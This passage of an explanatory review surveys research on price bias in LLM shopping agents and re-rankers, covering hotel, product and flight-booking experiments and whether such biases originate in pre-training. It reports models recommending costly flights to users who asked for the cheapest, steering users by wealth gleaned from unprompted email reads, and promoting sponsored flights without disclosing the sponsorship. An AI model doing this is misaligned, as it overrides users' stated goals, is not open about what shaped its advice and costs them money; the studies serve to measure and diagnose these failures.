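- **GPT-4o** moved by similar amounts in both directions. Its willingness to pay for the smartphone fell to about a quarter for the student and rose fourfold for the business traveller.
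- **Llama** moved further toward saving money. Its willingness to pay for the minibar fell by a factor of 17 for the student but rose by a factor of 6 for the business traveller.
- **Gemini** went to an extreme both times. It always booked the cheapest room for the student and almost ignored price for the business traveller.

Llama's uneven response might reflect a bias toward low prices, but it might also reflect a difference in clarity between the prompts. The student's description points directly to price, which is a single number on each card. The business traveller's description emphasizes comfort, which the model has to infer from the listed features.

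People's valuations varied far less than GPT-4o's. Business travellers in the human study would pay about 25% more than leisure travellers for each feature, while GPT-4o's value for club access was 79 times higher for the business traveller than for the student. The comparison is rough because the human travellers had not received these descriptions.

A description of a user is also weaker than an instruction. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews research showing that models follow such descriptions inconsistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon, and may rely on stereotypes. A model might choose an expensive hotel because it associates such hotels with business travel rather than because the prompt asked for comfort. Telling the model that "price does not matter" would be a clearer test, but the hotel study did not include that instruction.

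The study's results apply only to large models. The researchers also tried Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a Claude Haiku model, but left them out of the main analysis. These models had problems such as always choosing the first room, making choices that the features hardly explained, and seeming to prefer higher prices. Companies that want a cheap re-ranker might well choose models of this size.

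### Learning from past choices

A travel assistant may have a record of a user's past bookings but not the reasons for them. The Antwerp researchers tested this situation by adding examples of the user's earlier choices between two rooms to the prompt. After three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, willingness to pay for club access rose 6.4-fold for Llama, 8.5-fold for GPT-4o and about tenfold for Gemini. For Llama and GPT-4o, three past bookings had about as much effect as the business traveller's description.

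Three examples of the user making cheaper choices generally lowered the models' willingness to pay. A single example was less reliable. One clear case of the user choosing the cheaper room lowered Llama's and Gemini's willingness to pay for every feature, but raised GPT-4o's for every feature except the minibar.

Adding examples to a description did not always strengthen the effect. With the student's description alone, Llama slightly preferred a city view. After the researchers added three examples of cheap choices, it would pay HK$582 for a harbor view, more than it would with no information. More evidence that the user wanted to save money therefore made Llama less focused on price.

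### Luxury and practical framings

Shoppers often reveal what they want by mentioning the occasion. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether such remarks change how much weight models give to price and quality. The study used 100 products, each in five versions from budget to luxury, and had 12 models choose between neighboring versions. The better version always cost more, typically 2.2 times as much. One choice was between a graphite fishing reel at $29.99 and an aluminum one at $69.99.

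Before each choice, the shopper made either a luxury-oriented or a practical remark. There were five pairs of remarks:

| Subject | Luxury framing | Practical framing |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curiosity or an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out item |
| Shop | A specialty page with staff picks | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | A gift card | A regular checking account |
| Justification | A treat after hard work | An ordinary purchase |
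| Focus | How the product would improve the experience | How to complete the purchase |

All 12 models chose the premium version more often after the luxury remarks than after the practical ones, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. Calling the purchase a treat rather than ordinary had the largest effect, a 248% increase, and paying by gift card had the smallest, at 36%.

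When the user made no remark about luxury or practicality, the models chose premium versions at a rate much closer to the rate after luxury remarks than to the rate after practical ones. Most of the gap therefore comes from the practical remarks, which moved the models away from a default that already leaned toward premium products. That default is hard to reconcile with a general cost bias.

A rise in premium choices doesn't mean that price now counts for less. To measure that, Sun and colleagues raised the premium version's price in ten steps, up to double, while keeping its description fixed. They separately varied the quality of the description while keeping the price fixed. A simplified version of their equation for the log-odds of choosing the premium version is:

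log-odds = a + (β₁ × L) + (β₂ × x) + (β₃ × L × x)

L is 1 after a luxury remark and 0 after a practical one. In the price experiment, x is the logarithm of the factor by which the researchers raised the price. β₂ measures the effect of price after a practical remark and is negative. A positive β₃ means that the luxury remark weakened this effect. β₁ is a bonus the premium version gets regardless of its price.

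Suppose a is 0 and β₂ is −1. After a practical remark, doubling the price of the premium version cuts its chance of selection from 50% to 33%. If the luxury remark adds a bonus of 1 and β₃ is zero, the chance at the doubled price rises from 33% to 58%. The model chooses the premium version much more often even though the price weight is still −1.

The researchers could estimate these weights for ten models, giving 50 combinations of model and remark pair across the five pairs. In 26% of them, the luxury remark made price matter less and quality matter more, as the researchers expect of people. In 12%, it made price matter more and quality matter less. In the remaining 62%, the model became either more sensitive to both or less sensitive to both, which could happen if the remark made the model more or less decisive without changing how it trades price against quality.

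The remarks about focus come closest to saying that quality matters. After the luxury version, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B became more sensitive to quality, but also to price. Four Qwen3 models, including these two, all gave less weight to price and more to quality when they reasoned in writing first. Reasoning did not have this consistent effect with the other remarks, so it seems to help most when the shopper states the preference clearly.

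Price still affected the model's choices throughout these experiments. On average, doubling the premium version's relative price lowered its selection rate by 15 percentage points, while doubling its relative quality score raised the rate by 44 points. No shopper had asked the model to ignore price, so its remaining effect is not a cost bias.

### Asking for "the very best"

In November 2026, Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, published a test in which nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped for Christmas presents. Each model chose from ten invented listings, one of which was an obviously fake deal. The fake cost a fifth to a quarter of the usual price and had a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews. The fake scented candle, for example, cost $6, while the others cost $24 to $40. When the request asked for "the very best" present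 within a budget, the models bought the fake on 429 of 1,080 trips, or 40%.

The fake was the cheapest item and also had the highest rating, so a model that ignored price and chose the best-rated listing would have bought it every time. The models often bought the fake when asked for quality, but that may not reflect cost bias.

Other results suggest that the rating mattered more than the price. The models bought the fake on 19% of trips when the request expressed no preference, and asking for the very best doubled that rate. A search for the highest rating would explain the increase, but a preference for low prices would not. When the author removed the fake, a listing with 4.9 stars received 78% of purchases for all types of request combined, compared with 16% for a listing with a lower price.

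The low price may still have helped, because the models bought the fake most often, 53% of the time, when asked for the best value. To separate the effects of price and rating, the author would need to offer a perfect rating at a normal price on some trips and an ordinary rating at a very low price on others.

The test is better evidence of poor judgment about suspicious deals. In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. Across all requests, Claude Opus never bought the fake, while Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time. A trade-press author ran the test over two days, outside any academic study, but published every request and answer for others to check.

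### Does a cheap choice prove bias?

Suppose a user says that reviews matter more than price, and a re-ranker puts Birch ($140, rated 8.8) above Dogwood ($240, rated 9.3). The conclusion that the model is biased toward cheaper options depends on five premises.

The instruction may not have required the better-reviewed hotel to come first, because Birch can win even when reviews get more weight than price. If a model returns the same order with and without the instruction across many lists, it has probably ignored the user. The same result doesn't show this for one pair of hotels that was already in an acceptable order. An instruction to ignore price avoids this problem.

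The cheaper option isn't always worse. The fake Christmas deal, for example, was the cheapest listing and also had the best rating. Even among real listings, "quality" could mean reviews, stars or location. Naming one attribute, such as the review score, removes the ambiguity, but the result then doesn't show whether the model can follow a vaguer request for comfort.

Models can miss small differences in quality. Allouah and colleagues gave models eight products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to pick the better-rated product 72% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 29% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash never failed. The prompt did not mention ratings, so asking for the best-rated product might have reduced these errors. Still, a model that misses small differences in reviews but reads prices accurately will often seem to favor cheap hotels.

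The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, even though the user gets the cheaper hotel either way. A model that overlooks ratings may need a clearer list, while one that processes them and still favors low prices needs a different fix. Testing with larger gaps in review score would help distinguish these cases.

Birch might have come first because of its price, the position bias that Bito and colleagues measured, or a random mistake. To rule out random mistakes, a researcher needs some lists in which the best option is cheap and others in which it is expensive.

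The benchmark from Xue and colleagues comes close to this design. Their 8B model wrongly chose the cheaper product about four times as often as the more expensive one, which is hard to explain by chance unless the 449 pairs were much harder. In hotel bookings, Kireyev found almost no correlation (−0.09) between how consistently a model chose and how much it would pay for better reviews, so the less consistent models were not systematically the most price-sensitive.

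The evidence gives little reason to think that other language models would do the same. When the prompt mentioned a business traveller, GPT-4o still gave price some weight, while Gemini-3.1-Pro gave it almost none. The three recent models that Kim and colleagues tested did not favor cheaper products by default, so a user who asked them for quality would not have to overcome such a preference. Priyanshu and colleagues also found that asking for the most comfortable option raised the prices of the recommendations.

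A bias in one model matters to a company that uses that model, even if most other models don't share it. The company needs to check for bias toward either lower or higher prices. If a model favors higher prices for their own sake, as Gemini-3.1-Pro did with one prompt in the hotel study, a guest who wants a comfortable room could pay more for one that is no better.

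## What happens when the user asks for the cheapest option?

Some models recommend expensive items even when the user asks for the cheapest option. That request should be the easiest for a re-ranker with a cost bias to follow, because the bias and the request favor the same items. In one experiment, a model asked for the cheapest flight recommended tickets averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users, from the same catalogue.

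When a user asks for the cheapest option, any wrong first choice costs more, so one expensive answer is weak evidence of a model's preferences. A better test is whether the errors depend on who is asking, because random errors would affect rich and poor users alike.

### Thirty-two users called Alex

Priyanshu and colleagues built their September 2026 study around that comparison. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, by combining two versions of each of five traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. The users formed 16 matched pairs, each with one wealthy Alex and one who was short of money but had the same other four traits.

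The Denver-to-Chicago flights cost $91 to $883. The health plans cost $85 to $1,350 a month, and the doctoral programmes ranged from paying the student $20,000 a year to costing $61,000.

The model searched the catalogue with a tool that returned ten results at a time, and then submitted five recommendations. A re-ranker, by contrast, receives the list in its prompt. In some runs the model could also look up Alex's traits or open Alex's emails, but nobody told it to. The wealthy and the poor Alex had emails with the same subject lines but different contents. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, the wealthy Alex had $847,000 in capital gains and the poor Alex had $31,400 in wages.

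Each Alex made four kinds of request, each with five opening remarks, such as "I need to make a decision soon". Repeating these 20 requests for 32 users, 13 models, three catalogues and 13 ways of giving the model access to personal information makes 324,480 runs. Runs with no information about the user bring the total to about 325,000.

The main measure is the average price of the five recommendations for wealthy users minus the average for poor ones. The table shows this gap for seven of the models on flights, with all four kinds of request combined.

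| Model | Runs in which it looked up the user's finances | Gap with all traits available | Gap with finances blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | $198 | $4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | $177 | $17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | $176 | $1 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | $107 | −$11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | $92 | −$1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 30% | $14 | $6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 87% | $13 | −$2 |

Financial information caused the gap, which nearly vanished when the researchers blocked only that information. Blocking employment information instead left the gap in place, and raised it to $224 for Claude Opus 4.8. However, GPT-5 Nano checked the user's finances in most runs and still recommended similarly priced options to everyone, so looking up the information did not always affect the choice.

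Claude Opus 4.8 had a larger gap when it could open only two emails ($248) than when it could open all ten ($59). Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the other emails dilute the effect of the financial ones. When models could see only subject lines, none showed a significant gap.

Recommended prices rose more for wealthy users than they fell for poor ones. Compared with runs that had no information about the user, flight recommendations averaged $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones. For insurance, the figures were $172 more and $14 less. The larger increases could be a sign of a general bias toward low prices, even though they seem to count against one. If a model already recommends cheap items to a user it knows nothing about, it can't go much lower for a poor user, but it can go much higher for a rich one.

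### "Find the cheapest"

When Alex asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was $208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The study gives results by type of request for only these three models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest flight gap of all 13 models across the four requests, so asking for the cheapest flight seems to have removed most of it. The request apparently didn't reduce the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged $177 across all four requests.

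Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations to wealthy users averaged $336, which can't be correct under any ordinary reading of "cheapest". About a quarter of the 200 flights cost less than $200, so the five cheapest must average less than that. The $208 is the difference between the two groups, though the paper's discussion describes it as the amount users overpaid relative to the cheapest option. The cheapest flight cost $91, so the recommendations to wealthy users averaged $245 more.

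An average over five recommendations doesn't show which flight came first. A list with the $91 flight at the top and four others at about $397 would also average $336, and a user who booked the first result would get what they asked for. The paper illustrates a worse case. The user wanted the most affordable fare to Chicago, but the agent read three emails about money and recommended a $601 business-class seat, although the $91 ticket was available. The models rarely told users that they had weighed cost against anything else.

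Without any instruction about price, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always picked the product with a 1% discount in the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built. But a model that prefers cheaper items by default may still fail to pick the cheapest one when a user asks for it.

### What a price cap changed

Asking for a flight under $200 worked better than asking for the "cheapest" one. It brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

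Part of this improvement is automatic. Flights that meet the cap cost between $91 and $200, so a model that obeys the cap can't produce a gap of more than $109. Without a cap, the gap could in principle be several hundred dollars. But most of these models had gaps near zero, so they also treated rich and poor users alike within the permitted range.

Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user seems able to afford comfortably. For an executive, that might mean the cheapest business-class seat. A limit of $200 can't be interpreted this way. This hypothesis fits the results, but the researchers did not test it separately.

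The failures may also come from the search step. The search tool accepted constraints, so a model could search only for flights under $200 and never see the rest. Finding the cheapest flight might take many more searches, since the full catalogue filled 20 pages of results. Incomplete searches alone would not make a model treat rich and poor users differently, but a model that searched for business-class seats after learning that Alex was wealthy would never see the $91 ticket. The researchers logged every search, so they could check how often this happened.

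Re-rankers don't choose the search terms, so the cause of the failure affects whether they would share it. If the model misreads the word "cheapest", a re-ranker that receives a user's profile could make the same mistake with a fixed list. If the search is at fault, the re-ranker wouldn't have the problem, but the system that supplies its list might. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a model all the flights in one prompt, along with the profile and the same request.

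In some of the study's runs, the prompt contained the whole profile, as it probably would for a re-ranker, though the model still had to search for flights. Across all requests, the flight gap in these runs was $249 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $153 for GPT-5 and $136 for Claude Opus 4.8. So having to look up the profile doesn't cause the problem.

Priyanshu and colleagues list several limits. They invented the users and catalogues, and they made each Alex either clearly rich or clearly poor, which may make wealth a stronger signal than it is in real life. Each run covered one request rather than a longer conversation, and they never told the model to disregard the profile. They also excluded five of the 39 combinations of model and catalogue because some models invented items or prices.

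They argue that when a user asks for the cheapest option and the model recommends a more expensive one, it has replaced the user's goal with its own estimate of what the user would like. They don't claim that a higher price always harms the user. A wealthy traveler who asks for a flight without mentioning price may be glad of a better seat.

### When checking the price takes work

A model can also miss the cheapest option because it never looks at the facts it needs. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied this with Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where a model has to request each piece of information about a product separately. In one experiment, eight models chose between coffee products. Market Business News reports how often, on average, they picked the one with the lowest price for its weight:

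| Goal given to the model | Free lookups | $10 per lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

With the vague goal and the $10 charge, the models often didn't check how much coffee was in the package. Suppose one bag costs $9.95 for 250 grams and another costs $14.50 for 500 grams. A model that checks only the prices would choose the first bag, even though it costs $39.80 per kilogram and the second costs $29.00.

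The models also tended to skip the cents, which the shop listed separately from the dollars. Few real shops do this, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in a single field, though the models could still leave out the weight.

The 29% figure may not be a failure. If the shopper pays the $10 charge, checking the weights of two bags costs $20, far more than the few dollars it could save on coffee, so a sensible human assistant might also skip the check. The result for the specific goal is more revealing, because the models gathered the necessary information most of the time even when each lookup carried a charge. As with the $200 limit on flights, a precise instruction worked better than a loose one.

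A re-ranker normally receives every item's details at once, so it has no lookups to skip, but the prices it receives may be incomplete. If a hotel's listing leaves out a $40 nightly resort fee, the re-ranker may put that hotel first for a user who wants the cheapest option, and no change to the model would fix the error.

### Sponsored flights

Sometimes a model recommends the expensive option because the company running the service asked it to. Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Washington tested this with 23 models in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). Each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking website. Its system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, included an instruction to favor three sponsoring airlines.

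The model then had to suggest one of two economy flights from New York to Mumbai with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other cost between $500 and $699. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

The users in this experiment never mentioned price, so the models were not disobeying a request for the cheapest flight. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open models. When it added a line asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 2%.

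These results also don't show that the models prefer expensive flights. The operator asked for the sponsored flight, so a model that recommended it was following an instruction, even though the result was bad for the user. A researcher could test for a bias of the model's own by removing the instruction and checking whether the bias remains, or by making the sponsored flight the cheaper one. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random, which rules out a preference for particular brands, but the sponsored flight was always more expensive.

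The models still differ in how they balance the operator's wishes against the user's interests. The system prompt was only a suggestion, and the same wording produced very different rates of sponsored recommendations. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, which obedience to the operator can't explain.

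Here too, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well-off, averaging 64% for users such as a neurosurgeon and 49% for poorer users such as a warehouse worker. Reasoning before answering widened the difference, mainly by increasing sponsored recommendations to the well-off users. Some of the difference may come from the purpose of the trip, because the well-off users were going on holiday, visiting friends or attending a retreat, while the poorer users had to deal with an urgent problem.

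A second follow-up avoided this problem by stating how much money the user had and what commission the website would earn. Wu and colleagues fitted a logit model to the recommendations. Leaving out some rescaling, it is:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cₙ − cₛ) / w + γ × r × cₛ

cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The β term measures the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth. An extra $700 is 140% of wealth for a user with $500, but 0.35% for a user with $200,000. The γ term measures the effect of the website's commission.

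Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight 15% of the time to a user with $500 and 93% of the time to a user with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed these rates by at most 7 percentage points.

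In Wu and colleagues' study, the models recommended the sponsored ticket an average of 21% of the time when users could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when users could afford neither. Concern for people with little money therefore does not fully explain the models' recommendations.

In another experiment, models came closer to overriding an instruction. The user asked to book a flight on a specific non-sponsored airline, so there was nothing to recommend. Every model mentioned the sponsored flight at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. When models mentioned it, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of cases and left out prices in about 21%. They did not give false facts about either flight.

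### How the same mistake can favor cheap or expensive items

A re-ranker might receive the five invented hotels along with a profile of the user. A wealthy user asks for the cheapest hotel, and the model puts Dogwood ($240) above Alder ($95). A student asks for the best-reviewed hotel, says that price does not matter, and gets Alder above Dogwood. Only the student's ranking meets the definition of a cost bias. But both errors could come from ranking hotels by what the user seems able to afford instead of what the user asked for. A researcher who tested only students might conclude that the model favors low prices in general.

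The study by Priyanshu and colleagues provides some evidence of the student's problem. Even when users asked for the most comfortable flight, poor users got cheaper recommendations than wealthy ones. The wording didn't rule out considering price, and the results don't show which group got the less suitable flights. Still, the two groups got different answers to the same request because of a difference in wealth that neither had mentioned.

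Different causes should produce different patterns of error:

| Cause | Errors under "cheapest" | Errors under "best reviewed, price does not matter" |
|---|---|---|
| General pull toward low prices | No extra errors | Too cheap for all users |
| Guess about what the user can afford | Too expensive, mainly for wealthy users | Too cheap for poor users, and possibly too expensive for wealthy ones |
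| Missing or unchecked information | Too expensive for all users | In either direction |
| Operator's instruction to promote certain items | Too expensive if those items cost more | Toward those items, whatever they cost |

A model may have more than one of these problems. A researcher can separate the causes by giving a model the same list and both instructions with a wealthy profile, a poor profile and no profile, then repeating the test without the operator's instructions.

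The re-rankers that Xue and colleagues tested show that a model can wrongly favor expensive products even without a profile, a sponsor or a search of its own. The two that usually put the over-budget product first may have matched the product description and given little weight to price. If so, they would be poor at following any price instruction, but the failure wouldn't show when a user asked them to ignore price, because their rankings would already do that.

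## Does the bias come from pre-training?

Cost bias may come from pre-training, but this is only a reasonable guess. Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, measuring how much weight a language model gives to price right after pre-training and again after its later training. Experiments on other traits show that some leanings start in pre-training, and that later training can strengthen existing ones or create new ones.

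The source of the bias affects how a company can fix it. The company can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, but it can't change what a commercial model learned in pre-training.

### Four explanations

The web is full of advice on finding cheap flights and not overpaying for hotels. A model that learns to predict such text may also learn that good choices are usually cheap.

Later training could have the same effect. After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model on example answers and then reward the kinds of answers that raters prefer. Someone rating a hotel recommendation for a "typical" traveler may prefer a decent room at a low price because it is easier to defend than an expensive one.

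Models may also favor cheaper items because prices are easy to compare, rather than because of any preference for thrift. $140 is clearly less than $240, but deciding whether a harbor view is worth more than free breakfast takes judgment. A model that relies on the easiest comparison will often choose the cheaper item.

Finally, the model may infer from the prompt that the user wants to save money, for example because the user mentions being a student.

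| Explanation | Base model, before later training | Same later training on different base models | Changing the prompt or the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain-hunting text | Already favors cheaper items | Models keep their different leans | Little effect |
| Later training that rewards cautious choices | Little or no lean | Models end up with similar leans | Little effect |
| Price is easier to compare | Favors cheaper items if it can compare numbers | Similar leans in equally able models | Lean shrinks when quality is as easy to compare as price |
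| Inference from the prompt | Leans only if it picks up the hint | Depends on how well each model picks up hints | Lean disappears when the hint does |

More than one explanation can be true at the same time. For example, a model might learn from web pages that students want low prices, but apply this only when a prompt mentions a student.

### What the prompt and the list can explain

Researchers can test the last two explanations without access to a model's training. Some results suggest that ease of comparison matters. In the online store that Cherep and colleagues used, most models chose by price when ratings were equal. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, GPT-4o missed a slightly better rating far more often than a slightly lower price.

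Other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Sun and colleagues gave prices as numbers and described quality only in words, which should have made price the easier basis for a choice, yet the models leaned toward the premium version by default. All five models that Kireyev allowed to reason before booking became less willing to pay for better reviews, although written reasoning should help a model weigh attributes that are hard to compare.

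Kim and colleagues put two copies of the same product on a shelf, one at 0.8 times the normal price and the other at 1.25 times. When one of their models chose between the copies, it took the cheaper one only 58.7% of the time.

The evidence that models respond to hints in the prompt is stronger. Price had no effect on the choices of the three recent models Kim and colleagues tested until the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget. With that prompt, the models chose a product less often at each step up in price. Depending on the model, a product's share of choices was 1.3 to 2.0 times its average at the lowest price and 0.3 to 0.8 times its average at the highest.

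A hint can affect a model's later choice even when the new request doesn't repeat it. Sun and colleagues put eight example shopping problems before a plain question about a different product. The models chose the premium version 49% of the time when all eight examples had practical framings, and 74% of the time when all eight had luxury framings. The researchers suggest that models may infer what the user is like, and that later training may encourage this.

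Hints can have unexpected effects. When Kireyev mentioned a value-conscious client, all six models tested, including Gemma2 9B, became more willing to pay for reviews. Gemma3 27B's willingness to pay rose from $209 to $632 per review point. "Value" can mean a low price or good quality for the money, and the models may have responded to the second meaning.

However, inference from the prompt can't fully explain why most models prefer cheaper hotels by default, since they did so even when Kireyev's standard prompt described no traveler. They may have assumed a typical traveler who likes to save money, but they must have learned that assumption in training. In the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, models from several companies steered users by wealth, which they could all have learned from similar web text or from similar later training.

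### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

A base model has been pre-trained but has had no further training. Giving a base model and its tuned version the same hotel choices would show whether the cost bias was present before tuning.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) uses this design for a different problem, in which a cue such as a suggested answer pulls a model toward the wrong choice. It compares base and tuned models from five open families on identical prompts, so only the models' weights differ. Unlike the other base models, Qwen2.5-7B gave in to the cues about as often as tuned models did, so a finding about one family may not hold for another. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also compares base and tuned models, and argues that pre-training builds the mechanism for following such cues and later training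 adjusts it.

Later training can reduce biases or add new ones. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which biases found in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers) added biases that the base model lacked.

The closest experiment on an economic preference concerns risk. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave models a 13-question survey from personal finance. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and gambles such as a 5% chance of $100,000. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

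| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt encouraging risk | Prompt encouraging caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Under the neutral prompt, the tuned versions were slightly more cautious, which slightly supports the idea that later training rewards cautious choices. Tuning had a larger effect on how much the prompt mattered. The gap between the two encouraging prompts was 10 points for the base Llama model and 27 for its tuned version. If the same happens with price, later training might make a model slightly more likely to choose cheap hotels by default, but also make it follow "price does not matter" more fully.

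Wang and colleagues also had the models choose one lottery from each of several pairs and fitted economic equations to the choices. The best equation predicted 70% of the base Llama model's choices and 75% of the base Qwen model's, compared with 94% and 83% for the tuned versions. Base models may therefore be less decisive, so a comparison with tuned models should use the ratio of price weight to review weight.

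Both parts of the study are about gambling rather than spending less, so they don't show whether base models prefer cheap hotels.

### The same later training on different base models

The strongest evidence that the bias comes from pre-training is in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). The paper studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment, such as treating a 90% survival rate as better than a 10% death rate. None of the 32 was a preference for low prices.

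To measure each bias, the researchers compared a model's answers to two versions of a question. In one version, they might ask what share of a budget to allocate, and in the other, they first ask whether the share should be more than 74%. If the model gives higher answers to the second version, the 74 has influenced it. The scores run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no systematic bias.

Itzhak and colleagues started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction-tuning datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The researchers tuned each model separately on each dataset, which they call cross-tuning, and repeated each combination with three random seeds, which vary details such as the order of the examples. This produced 12 tuned models.

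If the tuning data caused the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar bias scores. If pre-training caused them, models with the same pre-trained base should have similar scores. The researchers tested both explanations with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble the other group.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette score |
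|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 |
| At random | 0.014 |

Base models therefore mattered more than tuning data, but even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. On average, models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base. For tuning data, the difference was 4%.

Pre-training can matter even when a base model seems unbiased. Itzhak and colleagues tested a form of belief bias, in which prior beliefs affect whether someone accepts an argument as logical. Both base models scored close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. Pre-training could likewise cause a price bias that appears only after tuning, so comparing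 base and tuned versions would not be enough to rule it out.

OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pre-training text, so the results don't show that the text caused the difference. The researchers found the same pattern in tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are similar in size, but those models also differ in other ways besides their pre-training text. In the main experiment, the researchers saved computing power by using a lighter form of fine-tuning and cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have weakened the effect of the tuning data. They also left out the stage in which developers reward preferred answers, where a bias toward cautious choices would be most likely to arise.

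A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and developers usually build it from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same human preferences. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The researchers found a matching difference in the word probabilities of the pre-trained Gemma and Llama models.

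They then trained their own reward models on different amounts of preference data. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of the difference between Gemma and Llama, and a similar difference between Qwen and the other two remained. Pre-training could therefore indirectly affect the prices of the options a model recommends. If a reward model has absorbed bargain-hunting advice, it may give higher scores to answers that recommend cheap hotels, and the model trained on those scores would learn to prefer cheap hotels.

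Later training can have a much larger effect when its examples deal directly with the trait in question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models to answer opinion-survey questions. They made 11 versions of the training data, in which the share of answers matching one group's majority view ranged from 0% to 100% and the rest matched an opposing group's view.

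Depending on the mix of training data, the same Llama base model agreed with Democrats in 0% to 99% of the political answers where it sided with either party. The models' answers were more lopsided than the data. On questions that the training hadn't covered, answers shifted in the same direction but by less. If price works the same way, a modest majority of training examples recommending the cheaper hotel could make a model favor cheap hotels more strongly than the data does.

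Developers can also teach economic preferences on purpose. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model to invest with a chosen attitude to risk. *MALLES* (2026) reports that models can learn from transaction records how shoppers respond to prices. Later training could therefore plausibly cause cost bias, but these results don't show that the data used to train ordinary commercial models contains such a bias.

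These results are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who used general tuning data that did not target any of the 32 biases. How much each stage contributes to price bias probably depends on how much shopping advice the later training contains, which companies rarely disclose.

### Does frequency in the training text matter?

In 2023, before the current debate about price, Hou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to put popular films and games near the top of its lists. They suggested that this happens because people write more about popular items, so those names appear more often in pre-training data.

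They could not count the names in the pre-training text, so they measured popularity by how often each item appeared in their recommendation data. Favoring popular items may also have been a sensible guess about what a person would watch next. Ranking films by popularity alone scored 52.3 on a measure of ranking quality, while GPT-3.5 scored at most 45.8 with the prompts they tried.

If people often write about a budget hotel chain, a model might rank its hotels highly because the name is familiar, which could look like cost bias. Kireyev found that 11 of 23 models preferred all five major chains to otherwise similar independent hotels, or 7 after accounting for neighborhood. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their chain preferences than models from different developers, which is evidence against a developer's shared training recipe as the cause. Kireyev notes that the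 models' choices can't show whether these preferences come from associations learned in pre-training.

Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving out hotel names. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* described rooms only by their features and price, and the larger models still generally gave price a negative weight, so familiar hotel names can't fully explain the default price bias.

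### Do models copy biases they read about?

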